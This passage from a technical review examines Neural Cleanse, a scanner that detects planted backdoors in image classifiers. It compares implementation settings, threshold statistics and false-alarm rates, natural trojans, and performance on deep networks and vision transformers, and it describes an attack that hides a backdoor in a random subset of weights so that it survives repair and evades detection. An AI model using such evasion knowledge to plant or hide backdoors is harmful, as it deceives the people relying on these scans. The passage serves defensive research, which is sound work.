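Most people who run Neural Cleanse use a port, and the ports differ in more than their hyperparameter values. One port is the *art.estimators.poison_mitigation* module in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library of attacks on machine-learning models and defenses against them. The module's defaults are a learning rate of 0.1, a starting λ of 0.001, up to 1,000 steps and batches of 32. It waits only 5 steps before changing λ and 10 before stopping early.

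It also penalizes the L2 norm of the mask by default instead of the L1 norm, which changes which masks the search favors. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squared mask values. On a 32 by 32 pixel image, a mask with the value 1 on a 16-pixel white square has an L1 norm of 16 and an L2 norm of 4. A faint mask with the value 0.1 on every pixel has an L1 norm of 102.4 but an L2 norm of only 3.2. If both masks send all images to the class, the faint mask therefore has the lower penalty under L2 but not under L1. Anyone reproducing Neural Cleanse with this library should set the norm to 1.

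TrojanZoo, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defenses, documents the same λ rule as the original Neural Cleanse code on the *model_inspection* page of its image package, TrojanVision. The rule raises λ by a factor of 1.5, cuts it by a factor of 1.5 to the power 1.5, and uses a patience of 10. TrojanZoo's other defaults are a λ of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.1 and 10 epochs per class, where an epoch is one pass over the clean images. If the patience counts epochs, λ can change at most once, in the last epoch, so the whole search runs at the initial λ and the rule has no effect on the results.

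BackdoorBench, another benchmark, lets the user choose the budget. Its *defense.nc* page lists arguments for the number of epochs per class and the share of the training data that the defender holds. The program also fixes the random seed at the start, which makes a run repeatable, but repeating it with the same seed doesn't show how much the mask sizes depend on the starting point.

In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) reimplemented Neural Cleanse and chose its settings by grid search, trying 20 configurations each on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The table compares their settings with the others.

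| Implementation | Learning rate | Starting λ | Steps in a row before λ changes | Batch size | Gradient updates per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, authors' code | Calling script | Calling script (0 at first) | 10 | 32 | Steps × batches per step |
| TrojanZoo | 0.1 | 0.001 | 10 | User's choice | 10 × clean images / batch size |
| BackdoorBench | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Epochs × clean images / batch size |
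| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | 0.1 | 0.001 | 5 | 32 | At least 1,000, unless it stops early |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 0.02 | No rule given | 128 | 100 |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum, ImageNet | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | No rule given | 128 | 200 |

The toolbox's figure is a minimum because its documentation doesn't define "step", which could mean one batch, as in most software, or several, as in the authors' code.

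Budgets given in epochs are hard to compare because the number of updates per epoch depends on the amount of clean data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, "10 epochs per class" means 3,910 updates per class if the scanner uses all of them in batches of 128, but 40 if it uses 1% of them. An experiment that varies the number of clean images at a fixed number of epochs also varies the length of the search, so it can't show which of the two caused a change in the detection rate. A reproducer should fix the number of gradient updates instead.

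Settings also don't carry over from one implementation to another. In the original Neural Cleanse code, 100 updates at a learning rate of 0.001 would move a mask value from 0.5 to only about 0.45 or 0.55, so the result would mostly reflect the starting mask. Lukas and Kerschbaum could use those settings because their search works differently. They list plain gradient descent as the optimizer, and their pseudocode adds an image-sized trigger to the picture instead of blending in a pattern through a mask.

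The starting λ has to change between datasets partly because image sizes differ. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 image, so at the same λ, the penalty on a mask covering the same share of the image is 49 times as large. The λ found by grid search was 2,000 times smaller for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, so image size accounts for only part of the difference.

### How much the settings have mattered in experiments

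There is little direct evidence, and it is mixed. Guo and colleagues varied λ on a traffic-sign model and found that it hardly mattered. This is expected, because the λ rule corrects a poor starting value if the search runs long enough. By contrast, Liu and colleagues more than doubled the detection rate by tuning on CIFAR-10. Their result makes the footnote's claim of insensitivity hard to accept for scans with very little clean data, though the success target was only one of the three settings they varied.

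The grid search by Lukas and Kerschbaum is a useful template for tuning a scanner because it doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. They planted their own BadNets backdoor in the model, using only the small set of trusted images a defender would have, so they could measure how well each configuration dealt with a known trigger. An operator can tune a scanner for detection the same way, by planting a known backdoor, scanning the model, and adjusting the settings until the scanner finds it. The operator also has to scan some models without a backdoor at each setting, since Liu and colleagues' tuning increased false alarms as well as detections.

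The values Lukas and Kerschbaum chose are a weaker guide to detection than to repair. They selected the configuration that best removed the backdoor without lowering clean accuracy by more than two percentage points, and a trigger that works well for repair need not have an unusually small mask. On CIFAR-10, their best λ (0.02) was the largest value they tried and their best learning rate (0.001) was the smallest, so better values may lie outside the ranges they searched.

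They also measured how the amount of clean data affects repair with Neural Cleanse. On ImageNet models with a BadNets backdoor, the attack still worked on 83% of images after repair with 1% of the training data, 77% with 2.5% and 62% with 5%. On CIFAR-10, more clean data cut the attack success rate from 53% to 11% for a patch that the attacker had partly hidden at random during training, but the rate went from 72% to 84% and then 79% for a faint overlay on the whole image. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The results suggest that more clean data gives better reconstructions of patch triggers, but they don't show how much it improves detection.

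### Local minima and restarts

Even with reasonable settings, some searches get stuck in a local minimum and end with a mask much larger than necessary.

The blending formula makes this likely. If g is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to a pixel of the blended image, the gradient for the pattern at that pixel is m · g, and the gradient for the mask is (Δ − x) · g, summed over the color channels. Where the mask is near zero, the pattern receives almost no gradient, so the search can't find the color that would have worked there. Where the pattern has the same color as the image, the mask receives no gradient. For example, suppose the attacker's trigger is a white square in a corner that is black in most images, and the search starts with a black pattern there. Changing the mask has no effect at first, and the pattern turns white slowly if the mask is small. If λ shrinks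 the mask in that corner first, the search may settle on a larger trigger elsewhere.

This fault doesn't show in the log of a single run, because the success rate is above 99%, the mask size has leveled off and early stopping has ended the search normally. Only a second search from a different starting point can reveal it. The usual remedy is to run each class several times with random starting masks and patterns and keep the smallest mask that reaches the success target. The smallest possible trigger is never larger than the smallest one found, so extra restarts can improve the estimate but can't worsen it.

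Every class needs the same number of restarts. Giving extra restarts only to a class that already looks suspicious biases the comparison, because the smallest of five results is usually smaller than a single result. On the sample traffic-sign model, the threshold of 2 corresponds to a mask size of about 38, so a clean class with a mask of 42 passes. If four more searches of that class alone find a mask of 37, the scanner flags it, although the same extra searches might have found smaller masks for the other 42 classes too.

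Restarts don't help when a clean class has a small trigger of its own. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe both problems as getting stuck in local minima, but the two problems need different remedies. In one of their examples, Neural Cleanse reconstructed an airplane-like pattern from a CIFAR-10 model that made the model classify images as airplanes, though the attacker had not planted it. The search had worked properly for that class and found a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that fools the model on most images. Ordinary image classifiers are known to have these. A better search would find them more reliably, which would make the clean classes look even more like the target class.

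### Calibrated trigger inversion

Their remedy for natural triggers is to compare the suspect model with a repaired copy of itself. Most small patterns that fool a clean model should fool both, whereas the attacker's trigger should work only on the suspect model. The method, which they call calibrated trigger inversion, has three stages:

1. Repair a copy of the model with a small set of trusted images. Lukas and Kerschbaum fine-tune the copy so that its internal representations of images differ as much as possible from the original's, while its weights stay close to the original's and its accuracy stays high.
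2. For each class, search for a trigger that makes the suspect model output that class and also lets the repaired copy output the correct class.
3. Score the class by how much better the trigger works on the suspect model than on the repaired copy, and use the highest score among all classes as the score of the model.

Reimplementers should be careful with the score because the pseudocode, read literally, can score natural triggers higher than real backdoor triggers. It takes the share of triggered images that the suspect model assigns to the class under examination and subtracts the share that the repaired copy classifies correctly. A real trigger that works on 100% of images before the repair, and leaves 95% correctly classified after it, would score 0.05. A natural trigger that fools both models on 99% of images would leave about 1% correctly classified and score 0.98. The caption of the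 paper's anomaly score plot describes the sensible version, which is the trigger's success rate before the repair minus its success rate after it. This gives the natural trigger a score of about 0 and the real trigger a score of at least 0.95.

In their experiments, calibrated inversion had a higher AUC than Neural Cleanse for every number of poisoned images they tried. The AUC is the chance that a scanner scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one. Calibrated inversion's AUC depended on the dataset. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger, it was 0.56 when the attacker had poisoned 5 images and 0.80 with 20. With 20 poisoned images, the backdoor worked 99% of the time. Calibrated inversion still ranked a clean model above a backdoored one in about a fifth of comparisons, even though Neural Cleanse was designed for this kind of attack. On ImageNet, with 4,000 poisoned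 images, the AUC was 0.97, but that figure comes from far fewer models, three for each setting, all started from the same pre-trained network.

The method also depends on the repair removing the backdoor. If the repaired copy keeps it, both models respond to the trigger in the same way, and comparing them removes the signal along with the noise. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack that hides the backdoor in a small random subset of the model's weights. The attacker must control the training process, not just the training data. After the repair, the trigger still worked on at least 75% of images, and the detection AUC was at most 0.66.

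### The cost of scanning many classes

The scanner's running time grows with the number of classes, and each search takes longer on larger images and networks. Scanning YouTube Face took 5.2 hours, or 14.6 seconds per class, whereas Wang and colleagues' upper estimate of 17 days for the 2,622-class face models works out to more than nine minutes per class. Restarts multiply these times, so five searches per class on YouTube Face would take 26 hours.

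Neural Cleanse's faster scheme cut the scanning time on YouTube Face by 75%. It relies on the observation that a few iterations are enough to rank the classes roughly by mask size, and that the remaining iterations mostly refine the masks. After every iteration, the scheme lists the 100 classes with the smallest masks and compares the list with the previous one. It stops the first pass when more than 50 classes have stayed on the list for ten iterations in a row. On YouTube Face, the first pass took 35 minutes, or about 1.6 seconds per class. Full searches of the 100 listed classes and 100 random ones took another 44 minutes.

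The first pass needs a different λ setting from the full search. By default, Wang's code keeps λ at zero until ten steps in a row have succeeded, so the early masks don't show how small a trigger could be. A switch in the code applies the starting λ from the first step, and a comment recommends it for early detection. Without it, a shortened search will rank the classes by masks that have not been optimized for size. The starting λ also matters more in the first pass, because the rule that adjusts λ has no time to correct it.

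Only the 100 random classes should enter the median and the MAD. If a reimplementation also includes the 100 smallest masks, half of its reference values come from the low end of the distribution, which lowers the median and makes the target class stand out less.

The saving depends on the number of classes, because the scheme always runs 200 full searches. If the first pass again takes about 11% of the full scan's time, the 17-day scan would shrink to a little over three days. A model with 43 or 65 classes needs the full scan, because there are no classes to skip. The scheme can also miss a backdoor that the full scan would catch, if the target class's mask is not among the 100 smallest when the first pass ends. On YouTube Face, the target's rank settled after about 12 iterations, but that is one model with a small, strong trigger. For a larger or weaker trigger, a reproducer should run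 the first pass longer and check that the list of the 100 smallest masks has stopped changing.

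## Choosing a threshold and counting false alarms

A scan's verdict depends on the threshold for the anomaly index. Wang and colleagues state that a value above their threshold of 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) apply the figure to whole models in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, stating that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. The statistics don't support this second interpretation, though many readers of a scan report will share it.

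### What an index above 2 means

The 95% and the 99.7% that Wang and colleagues give for an index above 3 are both two-sided probabilities for one normally distributed value. Half of the remaining 5% lies on the high side, which the scanner ignores, so if mask sizes are normal, it flags any given clean class about 2.3% of the time.

But the scanner checks every class and flags the model if any one of them is low. Suppose the mask sizes of N clean classes are independent and normal, and the scanner knows their true median and spread. Each class passes with probability 0.977, so the chance that at least one fails is

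1 − 0.977^N

| Classes | Example | Chance of flagging a clean model at threshold 2 | Threshold that would hold the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 21% | 2.57 |
| 43 | GTSRB | 63% | 3.04 |
| 100 | CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.28 |
| 200 | TinyImageNet | 99% | 3.47 |
| 1,283 | YouTube Face | Almost 100% | 3.94 |

The target class in Wang and colleagues' YouTube Face model scored 3.91. Under these assumptions, a threshold corrected for the number of classes would have narrowly missed this backdoor, one of six in the original experiment.

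The share of flagged models that have a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are among the models scanned. If 100 of 10,000 ten-class models have a backdoor, a scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 21% of clean ones will flag 90 backdoored models and 2,079 clean ones, so only about 4% of the flagged models have a backdoor. If half of the 10,000 had one, the figure would be 81%.

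### Why the formula fails on real models

According to the formula, Wang and colleagues' clean YouTube Face model had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing, and the clean face model with 2,622 classes had an even smaller chance. Both passed, so the normal assumption must be wrong for these models, and the 95% figure does not hold for them either.

Wang and colleagues note in a footnote that mask sizes can't be negative and have an asymmetric distribution, and they cite later work showing that the MAD also works for asymmetric distributions. That work supports using the MAD to measure spread, but not the 95% figure, which assumes a normal distribution.

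A mask can't be smaller than zero, so the highest index a small mask can reach is the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. In the sample traffic-sign model, that limit is 64.47 / 13.24, or about 4.9. If the median is low and the sizes above it vary widely, the limit can fall below the threshold of 2. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.693 and the MAD is 0.481, so a mask of size zero would score only 0.97. The scanner could never flag a class in such a model, however many classes it had and even if one had a backdoor.

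In the backdoored YouTube Face model, the scanner flagged 23 of the 1,282 clean classes, close to the 29 that the normal assumption predicts. The assumption was therefore roughly right for this model but badly wrong for its clean counterpart, which has the same architecture and dataset.

Other groups have found many false alarms. *MM-BD* (2022), which introduced a scanner that doesn't reconstruct triggers, also ran Neural Cleanse on 100 clean models. Neural Cleanse flagged 13 of 30 on CIFAR-10, 10 of 30 on GTSRB, 14 of 30 on CIFAR-100 and 7 of 10 on TinyImageNet. The false alarm rate is about twice what the formula gives on CIFAR-10 and far below it on the other three datasets. The comparison is loose because *MM-BD* chose the threshold that maximized each rival method's performance instead of fixing it at 2, and gave Neural Cleanse only one clean image per class on those three datasets.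 Even so, 44 false alarms in 100 clean models is a much higher rate than none in five.

*Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse, at a threshold of exactly 2, flagged 6 of 10 clean MobileNet models trained on GTSRB, even though the experimenters ran each search three times and kept the smallest mask. This 60% rate is close to the 63% in the table, but it is weak evidence for the formula because the paper chose this case as an example of a very high rate.

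### Correcting for the number of classes

Some later scanners build the number of classes into the score. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tests the most extreme class pair against a Gamma distribution, which takes only positive values and has a longer tail on the high side. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *L-RED*, use a simpler version with one score per class. Their score is the inverse of the size of the reconstructed trigger, so a small trigger scores high. They fit a Gamma distribution G to all the scores except the highest, r_max, and compute

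p = 1 − G(r_max)^K

where K is the number of classes. G(r_max) is the probability that one clean class scores below r_max, and raising it to the power K gives the probability that all K do. The scanner flags the model if p is below 0.05. If G(r_max) is 0.999, for example, p is 4% for a model with 43 classes, which the scanner flags, and 18% for one with 200 classes, which it passes.

*L-RED* looks for faint changes to the whole image rather than patches, but its scoring step would also work for mask sizes. It tested one clean and one backdoored model for each of four datasets. The clean models had p-values from 0.152 to 0.551, and the backdoored models had p-values below one in a million.

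The correction depends on the fitted curve being accurate far into its tail. With ten classes, the scanner has only nine scores to judge whether the tenth is a one-in-200 event. Leaving out the highest score also makes a clean model's spread look narrower than it is, which lowers p. *MM-BD* uses almost the same test (with K − 1 as the exponent) on a different score, at a nominal false positive rate of 5%. It flagged 4 of 30 clean models on CIFAR-10, 3 of 30 on GTSRB and none of the 40 on the two datasets with 100 or more classes. The overall rate of 7% is close to the target, and the higher rates on the datasets with fewer classes are expected, though the counts are small.

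*CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the test to language models but switches to a plain threshold when there are too few classes to fit a curve.

### Models with two or three classes

With two classes, outlier scoring breaks down completely. Qiu and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Let the mask sizes be a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is their midpoint, (a + b)/2. Both sizes lie (b − a)/2 from it, so the MAD is also (b − a)/2, and the index of the smaller mask is

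((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 · (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

In a two-class model, the mask sizes cancel out of the anomaly index. Masks of 1 and 1,000 give the same index as masks of 60 and 61, so Neural Cleanse never flags a two-class model. This rules it out for many medical tests, where the answer is either "disease" or "no disease".

Three classes are enough to produce a flag, but the result depends on how close together the two larger masks are. If the mask sizes are a, b and c in rising order, the median is b and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps. The scanner flags the lowest class only if the lower gap, b − a, is at least 2.97 times the upper gap, c − b. Masks of 60, 63 and 64 give an index of 2.02, so the scanner flags a model whose masks are nearly the same size. Masks of 16, 50 and 70 give 1.15, so it passes a model with one mask less than a third the size of the next. If the three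 sizes are independent and normal, the chance of a false alarm is about 23%. The formula 1 − 0.977^N gives only 7% because it assumes the spread is known, while the scanner estimates it from three numbers.

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, avoid comparing classes at all. For each clean image of one class, they find a very small change that moves it into the other class, and then count how many other images of the first class the same change also moves. The average share is their score. For any two images, either both changes transfer to the other image, or neither does, or only one does. The score therefore equals

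1/2 + 1/2 · (P_both − P_neither)

Without a backdoor, a change tailored to one image rarely works on another, so the most common outcome for a pair of images is that neither change works on the other image, and the score stays below 1/2. With a backdoor, the trigger works on every image, and the score should rise toward 1. The threshold is 1/2 for any number of classes. This argument assumes that the search finds changes close to the smallest possible and that transfer is rare in clean models, which has been observed but not proven.

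### Natural trojans

A natural trojan, or natural backdoor, is a pattern that makes a clean model predict a particular class, like the deer antlers that Liu and colleagues found. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) explains that ordinary training can produce one when a strong pattern in the training images is associated with a single label. The model learns the pattern as a shortcut, much as it would learn a planted trigger.

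Natural backdoors seem to be common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65. In one image classifier, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, sent 93.82% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images to one class. A planted trigger they show for comparison covers 4.6%. The 315 include triggers other than patches, some of which change the whole image, so most may not be the kind that Neural Cleanse searches for.

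Should flagging such a model count for or against a scanner? Wang and colleagues defend the flags that Neural Cleanse raised on 24 clean classes in their backdoored models, arguing that these classes are more vulnerable than the rest and that the user benefits from a warning. Tao and colleagues go further, arguing that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, since an attacker can exploit either. Guo and colleagues tested the idea on a traffic-sign classifier by pasting the patterns behind the false alarms onto clean images, and the model misclassified some of the images.

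*EX-RAY* (2021) takes the opposite view, describing natural features of this sort as inevitable and warnings about them as false. Its method finds the features that separate the victim class from the target class, and dismisses a reconstructed trigger made up of those features. This removed 78% to 100% of ABS's false positives, but false negatives rose by up to 30%, so some planted triggers evidently resembled natural features too. *MM-BD* calls ruling out natural features an open problem, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on backdoor detection, considers whether these features drive detectors' false positive rates.

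Whether a flagged clean model is a false alarm depends on what the operator wants to know. The flag is correct if the question is whether a sticker could fool the model, but wrong if the question is whether a supplier tampered with it, and the operator may then reject an honest supplier's work. Published detection rates concern tampering, because experimenters label each model by how they trained it. Flagged clean models therefore belong in the false positive rate, even if the flagged pattern works.

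Another weakness of the "useful warning" defense is that the anomaly index measures how much one class differs from the others, not how vulnerable the model is. If every class in a clean model has a natural trigger covering 1% of the image, the masks are all about the same size and the scanner passes the model, although anyone could exploit it. The scanner would also miss a planted backdoor of the same size in that model. Anyone who cares about exploitability should report the size and success rate of each reconstructed trigger as well as the index.

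Repairing the flagged classes does not always avoid the dispute. Tao and colleagues report that retraining removed the natural backdoors they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. But the training method in *Training with More Confidence* cut the average success rate of planted triggers by a factor of about 55 and of natural triggers by a factor of only 1.75.

### Fixed thresholds, calibrated thresholds and AUC

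A paper can report a scanner's results at a fixed threshold of 2, at a threshold calibrated on known clean models, or as an AUC, which needs no threshold. The same scores can look good or bad depending on the format.

An operator with a single model can apply a fixed threshold of 2 directly, and a detection rate measured at 2 describes what the operator would get on similar models. But the false positive rate is unknown in advance and can differ greatly between datasets and architectures, so the detection rate means little unless the paper also reports the false positive rate on enough clean models.

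To set a **calibrated threshold**, the experimenter scans known clean models and chooses a value that only a chosen share of them exceeds. With 19 clean models, for example, the threshold can be the highest of their 19 scores. If a twentieth clean model comes from the same source, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20, whether or not the scores follow a normal curve.

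That 5% is an average over many possible sets of 19 models, and a particular set may give a much worse threshold. *InstantForget* (2026), which calibrates a detector for single inputs, gives a bound that applies to models in the same way. With n clean examples and a target rate q, the true false positive rate is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no higher than

q + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

For a target false-alarm rate of 5% and δ = 0.05, the bound from 100 clean models guarantees only that the true rate is below about 19%. Lowering that limit to 10% takes about 740 clean models. The bound is conservative, but it shows that a handful of clean models can establish little. It also doesn't guarantee detection, since, as *InstantForget* points out, a scanner that gives every model the same score would satisfy it.

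The guarantee holds only if the clean models resemble the one under test. Qiu and colleagues found this problem with MNTD, a detector that trains a classifier on thousands of small models, some clean and some backdoored. MNTD has a good AUC in its own evaluation, but when they applied the threshold from the training models to 256 clean and 256 backdoored test models, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing. For one set of digit classifiers, the training models gave a threshold of −4.69, while the median score of the test models was 15.70.

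Most operators can't calibrate a detection threshold. Xiang and colleagues call calibration generally infeasible because the user has no clean models for the same task. *MM-BD* adds that a user who had one could deploy it instead of the suspect model. Researchers running a benchmark can train as many clean models as they need, so scanner users may not be able to match a detection rate reported at a calibrated threshold.

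**AUC.** The AUC depends only on how the scanner ranks models. Suppose a test has ten clean and ten backdoored models, with these anomaly indices:

| Models | Highest anomaly index of each model |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6 |
| Backdoored | 1.5, 1.5, 1.7, 1.7, 1.8, 1.8, 1.9, 1.9, 2.4, 3.1 |

The backdoored model has the higher anomaly index in 98 of the 100 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, so the AUC is 0.98. But only two of the ten backdoored models (20%) exceed the standard threshold of 2. A threshold of 1.65 would catch eight with no false alarms, but finding that threshold requires first scanning models already known to be clean or backdoored.

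Adding 1.5 to all twenty numbers causes the opposite failure. The AUC stays at 0.98, but every model now exceeds 2, so the scanner flags all ten clean ones. Something similar happened in *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, where Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten clean MobileNet models at threshold 2, while its AUC against ordinary backdoors was 0.84. The paper calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and reports AUC for that reason. This is reasonable for comparing attacks, which is the paper's purpose, but an operator can't use the AUC to decide what to do with one model whose index is 2.3.

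An AUC also depends on which score is used to compute it. In the same paper, Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 MobileNets when each model was scored by its highest anomaly index. The AUC was 0.73 when the backdoored models were scored by the index of their true target class, so part of the apparent success came from flagging the wrong class.

Pooling models with different numbers of classes can also lower the AUC, because the highest index in a clean model tends to rise with the number of classes. If mask sizes were normally distributed, the smallest of 10 would lie about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean on average, and the smallest of 200 about 2.7. A ten-class model with a backdoor and an index of 2.5 would then rank below a typical clean model with 200 classes. The pooled AUC would be lower than the AUC for either group, even if the scanner separated clean from backdoored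 models perfectly within each group.

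## Testing across datasets, architectures and trigger types

Neural Cleanse applies the same search and threshold to every model, from a small digit classifier to a photo classifier with 150 layers. Several groups have kept the scanner fixed and varied the network, the images or the trigger. Its verdicts changed a great deal, and the groups' results don't always agree.

### Deeper convolutional networks

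Qiu and colleagues ran the code that Wang and colleagues released on four large convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small filters across it. For each network, they trained one clean and one backdoored model on each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, for 16 models in total. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner on CIFAR-10 and a white triangle in the bottom left corner on GTSRB. Both covered 3.5% of the image, well within the range that the original paper reports as detectable. The backdoors worked on more than 99% of triggered images and reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.55 percentage points.

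| Network | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10: clean / backdoored model | GTSRB: clean / backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 19 | 39.0 million | Passed / flagged | Flagged / flagged |
| ResNet101 | 101 | 42.5 million | Passed / passed | Flagged / flagged |
| Inceptionv4 | 150 | 41.2 million | Passed / passed | Passed / passed |
| ResNeXt152 | 152 | 33.2 million | Passed / passed | Passed / passed |

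Neural Cleanse classified both the backdoored and the clean model correctly in only one of the eight combinations, VGG19 on CIFAR-10. It flagged three of the eight backdoored models and two of the eight clean ones.

Each combination has only one clean and one backdoored model, so the test shows that failures happen but gives little information about how often. With three detections in eight, the exact 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 9% to 76%. The GTSRB flags are hard to interpret. Two false alarms in four clean models are not surprising with 43 classes, and the flags on the two backdoored models may have identified the wrong class.

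Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks extract more abstract features, which makes the trigger harder to reconstruct. In their experiments, as the networks got deeper, the gap between the indices of clean and backdoored models narrowed, and the reconstructed triggers looked less like the white patch and more like images of the target class. The researchers point to depth rather than parameter count because VGG19 has more parameters than ResNeXt152 but far fewer layers.

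Later results make it unlikely that depth alone explains why Qiu and colleagues' scan failed on ResNet101. In *BAN*, a 2024 paper introducing a competing scanner of the same name, Xu, Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models that used the deeper, 121-layer DenseNet121. Neural Cleanse flagged 18 of 20 models with a patch trigger and none of 20 clean ones.

The two experiments also differ in trigger size. Xu and colleagues used a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, whereas 3.5% of a 32 by 32 image is about 36 pixels. On the sample traffic-sign model from the Neural Cleanse repository, a mask of size 36 would score

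(64.47 − 36) / 13.24 = 2.15

and a mask of size 9 would score 4.19. Mask sizes vary between networks, so these figures are only a guide, and Wang and colleagues caught much larger squares on their own traffic-sign network. But a trigger that scores 2.15 drops below the threshold if the clean masks shrink or spread out slightly, which a new architecture could easily cause. Search settings could matter too. Qiu and colleagues' description of the test gives no learning rate, number of steps or starting λ.

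Despite these failures, they rated Neural Cleanse the most robust of the three scanners because it works in common cases when its assumptions hold. ABS missed backdoors that worked on over 99% of images when the attacker had poisoned 11% of the training data. Its scores also varied with the network architecture. On CIFAR-10, its best reconstructed trigger fooled a clean VGG16 on 58% of images but a clean ResNet18 on only 21%, so a threshold chosen for one would not suit the other. They rated MNTD, which trains a classifier on thousands of small models, the least robust.

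### Vision transformers

In *We must protect the Transformers* (2023), Raj, Roy and colleagues compared Neural Cleanse on six networks: two purely convolutional, two that relied on self-attention alone (ViT and DeiT), and two hybrids. ViT and DeiT are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and use self-attention to let every token draw information from the others. The researchers rewrote the released code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and created each backdoor by training a model on clean data and then fine-tuning it on poisoned images.

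| Network | Type | Index on GTSRB | Index on CIFAR-10 | Shared neurons among the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-layer network | Convolution | 2.89 | 2.17 | 59% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolution | 2.18 | 3.09 | 45% |
| ConViT | Hybrid | 2.21 | 2.21 | 17% |
| Compact Transformer | Hybrid | 2.45 | 2.75 | 14% |
| ViT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.71 | 15% |
| DeiT | Self-attention | Wrong class | 1.31 | 24% |

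The scanner failed on both pure transformers, DeiT and ViT. On CIFAR-10, their anomaly indices stayed below 2, so it classified them as clean. On GTSRB, it picked the wrong class, which Raj and colleagues attribute to very small differences in mask size between the target class and the others. They list mask sizes of 0.73 and 0.79 for DeiT, and 0.81 and 0.819 for ViT.

The table has one anomaly index per combination and none for clean models, so it doesn't show the false positive rate. Several of the successful detections are also only just above the threshold, at 2.17, 2.18 and 2.21. They are still better than chance, since a false alarm on a 43-class model would rarely flag the right class.

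To find out why transformers were harder, Raj and colleagues first counted the neurons that responded to the reconstructed trigger, and found no significant difference between the networks. They then listed, for each network, the 100 neurons that reacted most strongly to the attacker's trigger and the 100 that reacted most strongly to the reconstruction. The last column of the table gives the overlap between the two lists at the end of the search. On networks with self-attention, the reconstruction mostly activated different neurons than the attacker's trigger did, so the search had found something other than the backdoor.

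The researchers also tracked mask sizes during the search. On the 6-layer network, the target class already stood out after a third of the run. The masks took longer to separate on the hybrids and longest on the pure transformers, where some clean classes still had smaller masks than the target. Stopping the search too early would produce the same pattern. Raj and colleagues don't report a rerun with more steps, so it's unclear whether the method fails on transformers or just needs more steps.

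Repairing the models by retraining them on images with the reconstructed trigger and correct labels gave a similar pattern. On GTSRB, the repaired ResNet-18 reached 94.6% accuracy, about the same as after repair with the attacker's real trigger (94%). ViT reached only 87.1% with the reconstructed trigger, against 96% with the real one, and the Compact Transformer reached 74% against 95%. The comparison doesn't include attack success rates after retraining, so it doesn't show whether the repair removed any of the backdoors.

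Raj and colleagues conclude that scanners for vision transformers should reconstruct triggers from image patches instead of single pixels. They argue that a transformer never handles pixels individually and that a trigger may be spread over several patches. They don't give an algorithm, but the simplest version would use one mask value per patch. For a 224 by 224 image cut into 16 by 16 pixel patches, this would reduce the mask from 50,176 values to 196.

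Their evidence that a patch search would work better on ViT is slight, and they call the comparison very preliminary. The pixel search reconstructed the trigger less accurately on ViT than on a convolutional network (a distance of 0.023 from the original trigger, against 0.014), but this does not show that a patch search would do better. A coarse mask would also make small triggers look much larger than they are, because a trigger of nine pixels would take up a whole patch of 256 pixels.

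More recent work also reports that transformers are harder to defend, but it covers Neural Cleanse in less detail. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) states that defenses that work well on convolutional models do significantly worse on transformers, citing BackdoorBench's results. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses and ran their own tests on three convolutional networks and the transformer ViT-B/16. To test Neural Cleanse and two later scanners, they poisoned ten models per setup on MNIST and CIFAR-100. On average, the scanners worked only slightly better on ResNet18 than on the other networks. This gap is much smaller than the one Raj and colleagues found, but it is an average over scanners and attacks. One of the later scanners was BAN, and four of its five authors also worked on this study.

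In the same study, patch triggers on CIFAR-100 worked on 98.9% of images with ViT-B/16 and on 97.4% to 99.3% with the convolutional networks, so weak backdoors don't explain the difficulty.

### Why some triggers leave no small mask

In Neural Cleanse, the target class should have a small mask because the attacker's own trigger is a solution to the search. This reasoning holds only if x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ can reproduce the trigger with a small m, which it can't for many attacks.

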